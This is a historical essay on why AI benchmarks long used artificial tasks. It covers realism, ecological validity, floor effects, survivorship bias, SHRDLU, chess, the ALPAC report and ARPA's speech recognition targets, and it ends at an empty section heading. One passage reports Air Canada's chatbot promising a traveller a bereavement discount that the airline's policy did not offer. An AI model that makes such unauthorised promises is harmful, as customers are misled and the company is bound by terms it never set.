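# Why early AI benchmarks used unrealistic tasks

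## What realism means and the competing explanations for its absence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, sentences to translate, exam questions to answer or faulty programs to repair. Because every system attempts the same tasks under the same rule, a laboratory can tell whether a new method beats an old one, and outsiders can follow the field from year to year.

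For most of the history of AI, benchmark tasks had little to do with people's jobs. Programs moved toy blocks, sorted iris flowers into species from four measurements, or answered multiple-choice questions. Developers began to publish benchmarks made from paid professional work in many occupations only in the mid-2020s. People disagree about why this change came so late. Perhaps earlier systems could not do anything more realistic, or perhaps the people who designed the tests wanted to measure something else or could not afford realistic tasks and the experts to grade them.

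### The parts of realism

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that a high benchmark score means little unless there is reason to believe that the benchmark gives a good estimate of performance on related tasks in the world. Realism is one such reason. A benchmark is realistic to the extent that its tasks, inputs, surroundings and grading match those of work that people actually want done. For example, an exam question about contract law is less realistic than a task that involves advising a client about a contract. A test can be realistic in one of these respects and artificial in another, so it helps to consider them separately.

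One part of realism is where the tasks come from. An examiner who wants to test the rules on accepting an offer invents a buyer, a seller and a letter lost in the post, with few facts beyond those needed to test the rules. A café owner who goes to a lawyer because her coffee supplier has stopped delivering has a problem that nobody designed, and it may involve contract law, insolvency law or no law at all. Benchmark designers have often worked like the examiner. According to *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), narrow benchmarks for language models often derive from tests for humans, such as school mathematics problems, or from older benchmarks for particular engineering problems. Fodor adds that few come with a theoretical justification for the choice of tasks, or with evidence that scores track performance on practically relevant tasks. Tasks drawn from real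 work can still be an unrepresentative sample. SWE-bench Verified consists of genuine problem reports from open-source software projects, but the research organisation Epoch AI found that five projects supply more than 80% of them.

Tasks also differ in length. The exam question takes perhaps forty-five minutes, while the café owner's dispute may last weeks. Long tasks are harder partly because small error rates accumulate, an effect that is hard to see in a benchmark made of short tasks. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never catches its mistakes, completes a ten-step job correctly about 82% of the time and a hundred-step job about 13% of the time.

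Tasks also differ in whether they are self-contained, meaning that they come with all the information and authority needed to complete them. The exam paper is self-contained, so the student has no need to ask the fictional seller for clarification. The café owner brings her lawyer a folder of invoices but forgets to mention the phone call in which she agreed to a later delivery date. The lawyer has to find out about the call, decide whether it matters, and get her permission before writing to the supplier. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, emphasizes this property. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast that Epoch AI released in May 2026, he describes even the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, as very self-contained. He says that, apart from web search, the system receives the documents it needs with its instructions and usually returns a single document.

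It is uncertain how much performance a system loses when it moves from tidy tasks to untidy ones. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls this loss a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may multiply the length of task a system can handle by a constant factor below one. If the factor were a quarter (an invented value), a system that manages four-hour tasks on a benchmark would manage one-hour tasks in an office. If the factor is constant, artificial tests overstate what systems can do at any given date but might still give the right rate of improvement.

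The surroundings of a task are the tools, people and rules involved in doing it. A law student sits alone with a pen, while a practising lawyer has precedents, colleagues, an opponent who reacts to each letter, and professional rules that carry consequences if broken. Saxon and colleagues describe a case in which the surroundings decided the outcome. Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a traveller a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not offer, and the airline had to honour the promise. The chatbot presumably ran on a GPT model that scored near the top on a large collection of general benchmarks. Nothing in those benchmarks corresponded to the airline's policy manual, so their scores could not have predicted the failure.

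Grading affects cost the most. In the same podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, sorts grading into three kinds: a program that checks the answer by a fixed procedure, a language model that acts as judge, and a human judge. The first kind is the cheapest, and the exam question fits it easily, particularly if the examiner rewrites it as multiple choice. The advice to the café owner is harder to grade this way because two competent lawyers might advise her differently, and the better letter may be the one that she understands and can bear to act on. Reiter (2025) describes this problem in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*. In his work on AI for medical patients, language models repeatedly produced texts that were upsetting or otherwise inappropriate for the patients, and he warns against ignoring such qualities just because they are hard to measure.

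An answer key can also be more precise than its subject allows. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer items from nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social situations. Their answers agreed with the official labels 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, which classifies remarks as supportive or unsupportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants often chose a middling answer with high confidence, so confusion about the questions doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A system that earned full marks on such a test would agree with the key more than with people.

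The parts of realism vary independently, so calling a benchmark realistic is vague unless one says in which respect. SWE-bench Verified uses tasks that arose in real codebases, but they are small, well-defined repairs with clear descriptions. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, is an exam in nearly every respect, but in 2025 its official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they applied to the human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses this example to show that evaluators can borrow an existing human practice of judging work instead of inventing an answer key.

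### Ecological validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before AI researchers did. Both now use the term ecological validity for how well a test represents the conditions its users want to draw conclusions about. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, a critique of the term, cites the psychologist Ulric Neisser's classic statement of the worry that an experiment's artificial situation may differ from everyday life in crucial ways, in which case its results may be irrelevant to the phenomena the experimenter wants to explain.

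A neuropsychologist who gives a patient a memory test wants to know whether the patient will cope at home. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of testing in schizophrenia, defines ecological validity as a functional and predictive relationship between test performance and real-world behaviour. It has two dimensions. The first is verisimilitude, or how closely the demands of the test resemble those of everyday life, which experts assess by judgement. The second, which clinicians call veridicality, is how well test scores predict everyday performance, and it can be established only with data.

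Realism, as defined above, is close to verisimilitude. A test can have little of it and still predict well. A written law exam looks nothing like a consultation, but it may be a fair guide to which human candidates will make competent advisers, since a person who has mastered the doctrine has usually acquired other abilities along the way. That inference is much weaker for machines. Fodor points to chess, automated theorem proving and other tasks that require intelligence in a person but that programs have performed without any general intelligence. Ying and colleagues favour tasks closer to life, but they caution that what is ecologically valid for a human subject may not be so for an AI system, and that there is no settled method for establishing ecological validity in comparisons between the two.

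The history of the term "ecological validity" is another reason to use it carefully. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, object that researchers now use the term differently from Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who introduced it. Brunswik used it for how reliably a sensory cue indicates some property of the world, and he called the sampling of situations in an experiment "representative design". Much of what AI researchers ask for under the name "ecological validity" is closer to representative design.

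Saxon and colleagues give the most direct definition for AI. They consider a benchmark ecologically valid when it meaningfully represents the setting where the system will be deployed. They see a tension between this aim and generality. A developer of a customer service agent needs to know whether it follows one company's rules, but a test of that shows little about reasoning or understanding in general.

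By 2020, before the recent turn to professional tasks, researchers already had practical proposals for realistic language tests. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), by de Vries and colleagues, proposes a four-step procedure. Researchers first identify a population of users who would get more done on some task with a language interface than with the alternatives. They then collect conversations through a "Wizard of Oz" simulation, in which a person plays the part of the machine. Next, they train a model, and finally they measure how satisfied users from the same population are with it. Applied to contract law, the procedure would start with people like the café owner and end with their verdict on the advice, without using an exam paper. The method is slow and expensive because it requires real users at both the beginning and the end.

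### The Epoch AI argument

*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a 2025 essay, addresses the gap between rapid progress on benchmarks and much slower change in the wider economy. It appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their writers' views and not necessarily the organisation's. The essay suggests that the gap may exist partly because researchers underestimated the rate of progress. For example, researchers who worked in 2016 on autoregressive language models, which produce text by predicting each word from the words before it, tended not to think of AI systems as performing economically useful tasks because they thought the systems were too weak. Benchmarks may therefore have been deliberately simple and relatively cheap stand-ins for real tasks.

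The passage attributes the simple tests to a judgment that useful work was beyond the systems, which led designers to choose a different kind of task. At first it seems to cite only the systems' actual weakness, which is a separate explanation. The word "cheap" suggests that money also mattered, since a designer with unlimited funds would not need a cheap stand-in. The passage therefore combines three explanations that later evidence might separate: weak systems, designers' beliefs about what the systems could do, and limited funds. Its wording is also tentative, and one example from one year is weak evidence for a claim about benchmarks in general.

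A hypothetical offer shows how the explanations differ. Suppose that in 2016 a law firm had offered a language laboratory a thousand anonymised client files free of charge, with lawyers to grade the answers. If the laboratory had accepted and its best model had failed on every file, weak systems would be the whole explanation for the lack of such a test. If the researchers had accepted and learned something from the scores, the obstacle would have been money. They might instead have declined because they wanted to find out how neural networks represent grammar, and client files would not have helped. Or they might have declined because they were certain their models would score zero. In that last case the cause is perceived capability, meaning what researchers believed systems could do or would soon do, and nobody would have tested that belief, though it may have been correct.

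Perceived capability matters because researchers' expectations can be wrong for years at a time. Scores on language tests between 2015 and 2021 give some evidence that people in the field underestimated progress. Researchers can also err in the other direction. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with web access. Adamczewski says in the podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like these, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than followed when systems got half of them right. He had underestimated how much doing a job differs from answering self-contained questions.

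### What each explanation predicts

The capability explanation is that benchmarks were unrealistic because systems of the time could not do realistic tasks. If it is right, scores on any early realistic tests should have been close to zero, and systems should have improved before realistic benchmarks appeared. Another version is that benchmarks were unrealistic because researchers believed systems could not do realistic tasks. It predicts that realistic tests should be missing for as long as researchers expected failure, and that when somebody built one, systems might do surprisingly well on the first attempt.

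According to the priorities explanation, researchers chose to measure something other than practical usefulness. They might have wanted to isolate one component of reasoning, compare learning algorithms on equal terms, or make a claim about general intelligence. This explanation predicts that designers passed over realistic tasks within reach of the systems of the day, and that when they explained their choices, they gave reasons other than the weakness of their systems. It also predicts that realism changed when different people began to choose the tasks, such as a funding agency with a practical problem or a company with customers, even if the technology had stayed the same.

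This explanation has some support from Burnham, who wrote a critique of benchmarks in about 2019 and recalls that people at the time did not put effort into matching their benchmarks even slightly to the distributions of tasks they cared about. Saxon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why researchers keep using benchmarks with well-known flaws: researchers' incentives do not match users' needs, good benchmarks are hard to build, and the allure of general intelligence attracts attention from the public, the media and investors. None of these reasons is that the systems are too weak. Saxon and colleagues also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to report results on the same few academic test suites while selling access to their models. The systems were by then good enough to have paying customers, so a lack of capability does not easily explain the unrealistic benchmarks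 of that period. However, these recollections and arguments concern only a few recent years and are weak evidence about the decades before.

According to the cost explanation, realistic tasks were too expensive to collect, run or grade. If so, realism should have appeared early where grading was cheap, and late or never where it was expensive. In the law office, a program can check whether a system has found the date on which a lease ends, but judging a letter of advice takes a lawyer's time. Tests of the first kind should therefore have come long before tests of the second, regardless of which was harder for a machine. Adamczewski thinks human grading would have been ludicrous for most of the history of benchmarking, because benchmarks had a thousand or so items and human time was far too expensive.

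The cost is still substantial. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* describes the older benchmarks as using tasks that are short, text-only, easy to grade, and that human experts can do better than the machines. Relaxing any of these conditions takes more time and money, according to the same piece. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* similarly says that new benchmarks are becoming ever more expensive to create and grade. Realistic benchmarks have multiplied anyway, so high cost cannot be a barrier in itself. It matters only relative to what somebody will pay for the answer.

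Recent history alone is not enough to decide between the three explanations, because the factors they rely on changed together. Burnham notes that benchmarking used to be an almost purely academic exercise, done alongside the people who developed the models, whereas companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on developing AI. In the 2020s, systems became far more capable, budgets grew, and commercial developers joined academics in choosing the tasks. Each explanation therefore predicts more realism over this period. Older cases are more useful when only one of these factors changed. The explanations can also all be partly true, and they interact, most obviously when a test is so hard that every system fails it.

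### The floor effect

A floor effect is the loss of information that occurs when nearly every system scores close to zero. Its size is easy to calculate, given a way to hold the difference between two systems constant while task difficulty changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single numerical scale to compare models across different tests. A simple version of the idea uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the better of two systems has twice the other's odds of success on each task, whatever its difficulty.

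If one system has twice another's odds of success, the gap between their success rates depends on how hard the tasks are. On hard tasks where the weaker system succeeds 2.0% of the time, its odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Doubling them gives 0.0408, a success rate of 3.9%, so the gap is 1.9 percentage points. On easier tasks where the weaker system succeeds 41% of the time, its odds are 0.695. Doubling them gives 1.39, a success rate of 58%, so the gap is 17 percentage points.

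Whether a gap between two systems' scores is meaningful depends on how much the scores fluctuate by chance. The standard error is the usual measure of the typical size of that fluctuation. If the systems have success rates p and q, and each attempts its own independent sample of n tasks, the standard error of the gap is √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n). With 100 tasks, it is 2.4 percentage points on the hard test and 7.0 on the easier one. But from the hard test to the easier one, the gap increases by a much larger factor than the standard error does. Researchers commonly take a gap seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors.

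| Weaker system's success rate | Better system's success rate | Gap with 100 tasks, in standard errors | Tasks needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 | about 12,000 |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 0.8 | about 620 |
| 41% | 58% | 2.5 | about 66 |
| 96.1% | 98.0% | 0.8 | about 620 |

On the hard test with 100 tasks, the weaker system would equal or beat the better one by chance in about 28% of trials, compared with fewer than 1% on the easier test. The top row of the table shows the extreme case. When success is rare, the required number of tasks is roughly twelve divided by the weaker system's success rate, so it grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. The bottom row mirrors the second because a test on which every system succeeds is as uninformative as one on which every system fails. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it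 no longer separates them.

These numbers assume independent samples, which makes them somewhat too large for ordinary practice, where both systems attempt the same tasks. At the other extreme, if the better system solves every task the weaker one solves and some others, the requirement falls to about 200 hard tasks or about 20 easier ones. The ratio is still about ten to one, so the argument holds under either assumption.

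Choosing easier tasks is therefore rational for anyone who wants to compare methods. A researcher with a new learning algorithm needs to know whether it beats the old one, and she can't tell from a test on which both score around 2% unless the test is very large. Large tests of realistic work are expensive. AI Engineer (2026) reports a conference speaker's hypothetical estimate for programming tasks that each take a software engineer sixty hours to create. At a salary of $500,000 a year, each task would cost $15,000, so 620 tasks would cost $9.3 million and 66 would cost about $1 million. The figures are a rough guess based on present-day salaries, but they illustrate how the floor effect makes realistic tests more expensive when systems are weak, because more tasks are needed to tell the systems apart.

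The floor effect is a reason to choose easy tasks, but easy tasks need not be artificial. A test designer who found client advice hopelessly hard could have looked for simpler law office work, such as finding the notice period in a lease or sorting the morning's post by client. If such tasks were available and some systems could do some of them, the floor effect gives no reason to prefer toy blocks. A better test of the priorities explanation is therefore whether designers looked for easy real tasks before they turned to artificial ones, rather than whether they avoided hard ones.

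A score of zero is also useful to people who are not comparing methods. If a system fails on all of 100 representative client files, its true success rate is very probably below 3%, which is enough for a law firm to decide against buying it. Burnham recommends such tests today. He would choose tasks that AI plainly cannot do and repeat the trial about every four months to notice any jump in capability. He also says that it used to be too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero. Researchers could have run such trials at any time in the past, but they seldom seem to have done so. If the surviving record is representative, this suggests that they cared more about comparing methods than about tracking how far AI was from doing useful work.

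### Missing failures

There is reason to think that the surviving benchmarks differ systematically from the full set that once existed, a problem historians call survivorship bias. A benchmark survives in the literature because other researchers use it to separate their systems from those of their rivals. A realistic test that every system failed would have attracted few users and citations, and its makers may never have published it.

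A hypothetical example shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose researchers built 100 realistic tests and 100 artificial ones, and every system failed on 90 of the realistic tests and 10 of the artificial ones. Suppose also that half of the tests that distinguished between systems are still on record, but only a tenth of those on which every system failed. The record would then contain 14 realistic tests and 46 artificial ones, suggesting a preference of more than three to one for artificial tasks when researchers had none. Every system would have failed on 9 of the 14 surviving realistic tests, or 64%, when the true share was 90%. Both errors make the capability explanation look weaker than it is and the priorities explanation look stronger.

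Designers' published explanations have a similar weakness. A researcher whose first, realistic benchmark produced only zero scores has little reason to mention it in the paper introducing an easier one, where the simplicity of the tasks will look like a scientific virtue. A published rationale is therefore better evidence when it dates from before the first results, as in a funding proposal or the announced rules of a contest. Contests are also useful because a total failure is hard to forget when the organisers have set a date and invited the public.

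## Blocks world and chess, 1950s to 1970s

Early AI researchers reported few scores, but they explained their choice of tasks in dissertations, articles and funding proposals. Much of their best-remembered work concerned either chess or the blocks world, a real or simulated table top with cubes, pyramids and boxes that a program had to recognise, describe or rearrange. In the same years, the US government funded research on a realistic task, translating Russian scientific papers, and in 1966 an official committee reported that this research had achieved little.

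### SHRDLU

The most famous blocks-world program is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A person typed English sentences at a terminal, and the program replied in English and moved blocks with a simulated arm on a display screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* (1971) lists what Winograd gave the program in advance: a grammar of English, a vocabulary of about 200 words, facts and methods concerning blocks, and a description of the scene. SHRDLU had no camera, so it avoided visual errors such as mistaking a shadow for an edge.

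When the arm is holding a block and the user asks SHRDLU to find a taller one and put it in the box, the grammar program picks out the phrase describing the taller block, while other routines check whether anything in the scene fits the description. A planning program then works backwards from the goal. The arm must be empty before it can lift the taller block, so it has to put down the one it holds, which requires a clear space. SHRDLU kept a record of its goals and actions. In the published dialogue, the user asks why it had picked up a pyramid, and the program answers that it did so to get rid of it. Further questions lead back through the chain of goals until the program gives the user's own request as the reason. The user also defines a "steeple" as a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU builds one.

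Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, printed this dialogue in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), a request for money from the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They warned that the program would do less well if the user decided to "change the subject". The dialogue used most of the program's vocabulary, and the program could not even discuss how the faces and edges of its blocks were related.

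Some ambiguity remained in the miniature setting. When the user told SHRDLU to grasp "the pyramid" and the scene contained several, it replied that it did not understand which one he meant. But the setting had none of the ambiguities that people resolve with general knowledge. Winograd gives the example of city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader has to know something about councils and protesters to decide who "they" are. SHRDLU needed no such knowledge, because its table top held only objects that the programmer had already described.

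SHRDLU's dialogue was a demonstration rather than a benchmark. There was no fixed set of tasks or scoring rule, and Winograd did not compare its answers with a rival program's on the same questions. Readers cannot estimate how often a program fails from a successful conversation selected by its author. The blocks world is therefore useful evidence of what researchers chose to study and why, but it provides little evidence of how their programs would have scored on anything else. Chess came closer to a benchmark because every game has a result, and from 1970 programs met in an annual American tournament.

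### The reasons researchers gave

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the case for chess in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play it, before any program could play a full game. He wrote that chess has sharply defined moves and a clear goal, and that people generally think playing it well requires thought. He also considered it neither trivial nor too hard for a satisfactory solution, and thought its discrete structure suited a digital computer. Shannon conceded that chess might have no practical importance but hoped that it would help with more significant problems, including translation. His reasons deserve some weight because he had no results to explain away. They are still not purely scientific, because his points about the game's difficulty and its fit with digital computers are judgements about what computers could manage.

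The *Lighthill Report* (1973), a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, records that several later researchers considered chess and draughts ideal because the games left great scope for ingenuity and required little programming of inessential features.

By the end of the 1960s, Minsky and Papert had come to prefer blocks to puzzles, games and theorem-proving. They thought the central problem of AI was how to use many kinds of knowledge in one system, and in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) they considered blocks and children's stories better suited to studying this problem. Reasoning about blocks requires knowledge of shape, support, space and cause, and MIT researchers used blocks to study vision and learning as well as language.

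Minsky and Papert called such a setting a micro-world. In 1970 they described it as a "fairyland", so simplified that almost every statement about it would be untrue of the real world. To defend the use of a false model, they gave the example of an engineer who analyses a physical system as if its parts were perfectly rigid and free of friction. His equations show infinite resistance at a certain frequency. He knows this is absurd, but takes it as a sign that the real system resonates somewhere near that frequency, and he builds a slightly less simple model to study that range.

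Patrick Winston's learning program, also from MIT, shows how researchers could benefit from such a simple setting. Winston showed it an arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. He then showed it a structure whose uprights touched and told it that this was not an arch, and the program added a rule against contact. After another counterexample, in which the top block had no support, it added a rule requiring support. When Winston showed it an arch with a wedge on top, it loosened its description of the top block. Any two real buildings would have differed in dozens of ways at once, and it would have been hard to tell what the program had learned from each difference.

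Minsky and Papert also acknowledged their systems' limits. The goal in their 1970 proposal was a vision system that could analyse a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, or guide an assembly line. Their existing systems worked only in clean scenes of very simple objects with few shadows or reflections. They wrote that programs hardly approached the competence of a small child on anything that required an understanding of time, people's desires or economics, and they hoped for more capacity on "real (instead of toy) problems". These statements show that they regarded blocks as a stage on the way to harder material, though not that they cared most about usefulness, since a proposal to a military sponsor is likely to promise practical results. In *Proposal to Arpa for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, the next step was electronic components, with their curves, highlights and colours.

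### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation researchers began with the practical task. Their sponsors, including the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, wanted Russian technical papers in readable English. The sponsors set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as producing useful target text from source text without human translation or editing. The committee concluded that, by this definition, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine and there was no immediate prospect of it. In 1962, after eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

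The committee also reported a test of how well people could read the results. Researchers gave readers the same Russian documents as a human translation, as raw output from an Air Force system, and as output that an editor had corrected. The table gives the losses compared with human translation.

| Subject and type of text | Loss of accuracy | Extra reading time | Loss of comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
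| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% | 11% | 23% |

These figures are far from a floor effect. Readers probably used their own knowledge to make up for some of the machine's errors, but the test still showed clear differences between raw and corrected text, and it could presumably have ranked different systems. ALPAC came close to such a comparison when it printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. Two of them translated the term for guinea pigs correctly, while another produced "maritime piglets". Language systems could therefore be evaluated realistically in the 1960s, at least by a sponsor with a practical question.

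Machine translation failed partly for economic reasons. It had to compete with human translators, who were cheap and in oversupply, costing the government between $9 and $66 per thousand words. ALPAC saw more promise in using computers to help translators. At a German military agency, a machine printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in order of appearance. Translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average than those with it, who made a third fewer errors. Looking up terms was a real task that computers could already do well, even though they could not yet do the difficult part of translation.

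The ALPAC committee distrusted small demonstrations. In 1954 Georgetown and IBM had presented translations of short, selected sentences about products such as crude oil and dynamite. These translations read better than the output of full systems ten years later, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Pierce added that work with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive, and that researchers could face the real problems only by working with a large enough grammar, dictionary and body of text.

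Winograd drew a different lesson from the failure of machine translation. In his account, every translation project had run into trouble because the computer lacked knowledge of the subject. He therefore chose a subject, blocks, that was small enough for him to give the program the knowledge it needed. His reason was scientific, but it was also a response to the failure of a realistic project.

The ALPAC report also affected how researchers could justify their work. ALPAC distinguished research of scientific interest from research that promised early practical gains. It saw no practical case for machine translation, but Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics as a science. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. Anyone who applied for money to study language after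 1966 had good reason to emphasise science, whatever their original motive.

### The critics

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. For example, five different blocks can stand in stacks on a table in 501 ways, if only the order within each stack matters. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million ways, and eleven in about 14 times as many, so doubling a computer's speed would not give it time to check every arrangement of even one more block. Lighthill concluded that programs for such "play situations" succeeded only when the programmer had put in a great deal of human knowledge about each problem.

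In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, complained that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but no specific papers. McCarthy also thought problem-solving was worth studying for its own sake, whatever its uses in industry or brain research. Minsky and Papert at MIT agreed with Lighthill that general search would not be enough to overcome the combinatorial explosion. *Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the MIT group's aims by Minsky, Papert and colleagues, already described the space of possible solutions to interesting problems as enormous. By 1970 Minsky and Papert were criticising theorem-proving programs that worked acceptably on small bodies of knowledge but stalled as the restrictions were relaxed. They used micro-worlds to study how to organise the knowledge needed to guide search.

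Lighthill also gave limited computer power as one reason researchers had kept to chessboards and table tops. Winograd's memory figures make this plausible. SHRDLU's dictionaries took up about 7,700 words of computer memory for a vocabulary of 200, or nearly 39 for each English word. At that rate, a vocabulary of 10,000 would have needed about 385,000 words of memory, but a program on Winograd's PDP-10 could address only about 262,000. A more compact design might have fit, but researchers could not have reached that vocabulary just by adding entries to the existing dictionaries.

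The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more fundamental objection in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*. Minsky and Papert had hoped to build models of several micro-worlds and eventually "knit them together". Dreyfus replied that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world, because it leaves out the background of purposes, habits and social practices that runs through everything people do. People rely on that background to understand even activities like buying or bargaining. If he is right, adding more micro-worlds would never produce common sense.

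Minsky and Papert had run into a similar difficulty with a children's story in which Janet tells a boy that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. To recognize that she is bargaining, rather than take her words literally, a program needs some grasp of owning, wanting, persuading, and the relative value of food and toys. The list of such knowledge at first seemed endless, but they decided that it was "only large" and guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence to the real world. Much of the disagreement with Dreyfus is about whether that is true, and nobody in the 1970s had a system large enough to find out.

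SHRDLU's later history gives Dreyfus some support. In 1971 Winograd wrote that its language programs did not depend on any special subject and that people had adapted them to other uses. He was less confident in an oral history recorded in 1991, where he recalled working through the program's published dialogue line by line. He said that a question close to one in the dialogue would probably have got an answer, but that he had not tried to make something another person could sit down and use. Nobody had pressed him to, because the pressure was for a good demonstration. SHRDLU may therefore have failed to grow both because its method was limited and because its audience rewarded demonstrations.

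Drew McDermott, an AI researcher trained at MIT, objected in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) to programmers who called a routine something like "understand" and then took the name as evidence of what it did. He suggested using a meaningless label instead, so that the programmer would have to show that the routine deserved a better one. He also complained about papers that described an improved but unbuilt version of a program, and he wanted more carefully documented failures. Some researchers were more candid, as Minsky and Papert were in their warnings about SHRDLU, but readers can't learn from a warning how often a program fails. McDermott's complaint supports the suspicion that many failures are missing from the record of early AI.

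### Capability or priorities

The evidence partly supports the capability explanation. Translation systems fell well short of their goal, and vision programs could not handle an ordinary desk, as Minsky and Papert acknowledged when they asked for funding. But the translation scores were not close to zero, and some realistic work was feasible. DENDRAL, a Stanford program, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and even Lighthill praised it. Minsky and Papert wrote that programs for hard technical problems had become almost routine where the necessary knowledge could take a restricted form, but they thought the important problems lay elsewhere.

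This fits the priorities explanation, and so does the difference between the tasks that sponsors and researchers chose. Agencies that wanted to read Russian tested translations of Russian, while researchers at MIT who wanted to understand intelligence worked with blocks. The cost of grading explains less, since the government was willing to test human readers. Chess may still have been more appealing because its results were free and unambiguous.

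Everyday tasks were both hard and scientifically interesting because they required broad knowledge, which programs lacked and which Minsky and Papert wanted to learn how to organise. It is therefore difficult to tell whether researchers chose blocks because a real desk was too difficult or because blocks made a cleaner experiment, and Winograd seems to have had both reasons. If researchers had passed over a realistic task that required broad everyday knowledge but that a program of 1970 could do, their priorities would be the better explanation. The systems of the time were too weak to do any such task.

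## Speech recognition tests and driverless car races, 1971 to 2007

The defence agency that paid for much of MIT's work on blocks also paid for research on speech recognition and, later, for races between driverless vehicles. It was called ARPA until 1972 and DARPA for most of the time since. In both fields, the agency also set targets, commissioned shared test material and decided when to make the tests harder. If tests were artificial mainly because researchers preferred them that way, they should have become realistic soon after a sponsor with practical needs took charge.

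### The 1,000-word target

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, published *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a hostile letter about the field. He argued that people don't hear every word clearly and guess much of what was said from the sense of the conversation, so a machine that could type whatever it heard would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Programs of the time reached about 95% accuracy with small vocabularies and few speakers, and Pierce saw no economically sound use for them. He also accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit, and of building elaborate systems without learning anything when they failed.

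Two years later, a study group of scientists led by Allen Newell proposed a research programme with definite targets, which Raj Reddy, a member of the group, describes in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Within five years, a system was to accept connected speech, in which words run together without pauses, from many speakers. It was to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, misunderstand less than 10% of what people asked, and take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself on a fast computer. ARPA adopted the scientists' plan as its Speech Understanding Research programme, and Reddy went on to lead the Carnegie Mellon University team that met the targets.

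The targets also allowed for the systems' weakness by restricting the speaker to one narrow subject and a grammar written for it, which made the task much easier. Harpy, the most successful of the Carnegie Mellon systems, answered requests to find documents. Its designers compiled all the permitted sentences into a single network in which each path was one way of pronouncing one sentence. As the sound came in, Harpy kept the best path so far and any that were nearly as good, and dropped the rest. On average, only about 33 of its 1,011 words could come next at any point in a sentence.

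In September 1976 Harpy met the specification, misunderstanding 5% of requests. Reddy calls the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. But by his own figures, accuracy depended heavily on the constraints. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, misunderstood 16% of requests under Harpy's simple grammar and 26% under a more complex one. In a separate test on strings of spoken digits, Harpy got 2% of the words wrong when its sound templates were fitted to the individual speaker, 7% when all speakers shared the same templates, and up to 11% over a telephone line. Reddy also acknowledges that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words.

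By Reddy's account, researchers had almost no experience with connected speech when the group set these targets. The 1,000-word target was therefore a guess about what systems would soon be able to do, and it was a good guess. The scientists chose a task easier than real conversation because they believed real conversation was out of reach, so the capability explanation applies here to perceived capability. None of the evidence suggests that they found document requests more interesting than ordinary talk.

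DARPA did not follow this success with a larger programme, and it stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years. Pierce's letter cannot be the only reason, since ARPA started the programme two years after he published it. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of machine-learning data, attributes the wider loss of confidence to AI research that often promised more than it could deliver. Meeting a target on a heavily restricted task was evidently not enough to restore that confidence.

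### Charles Wayne's programme

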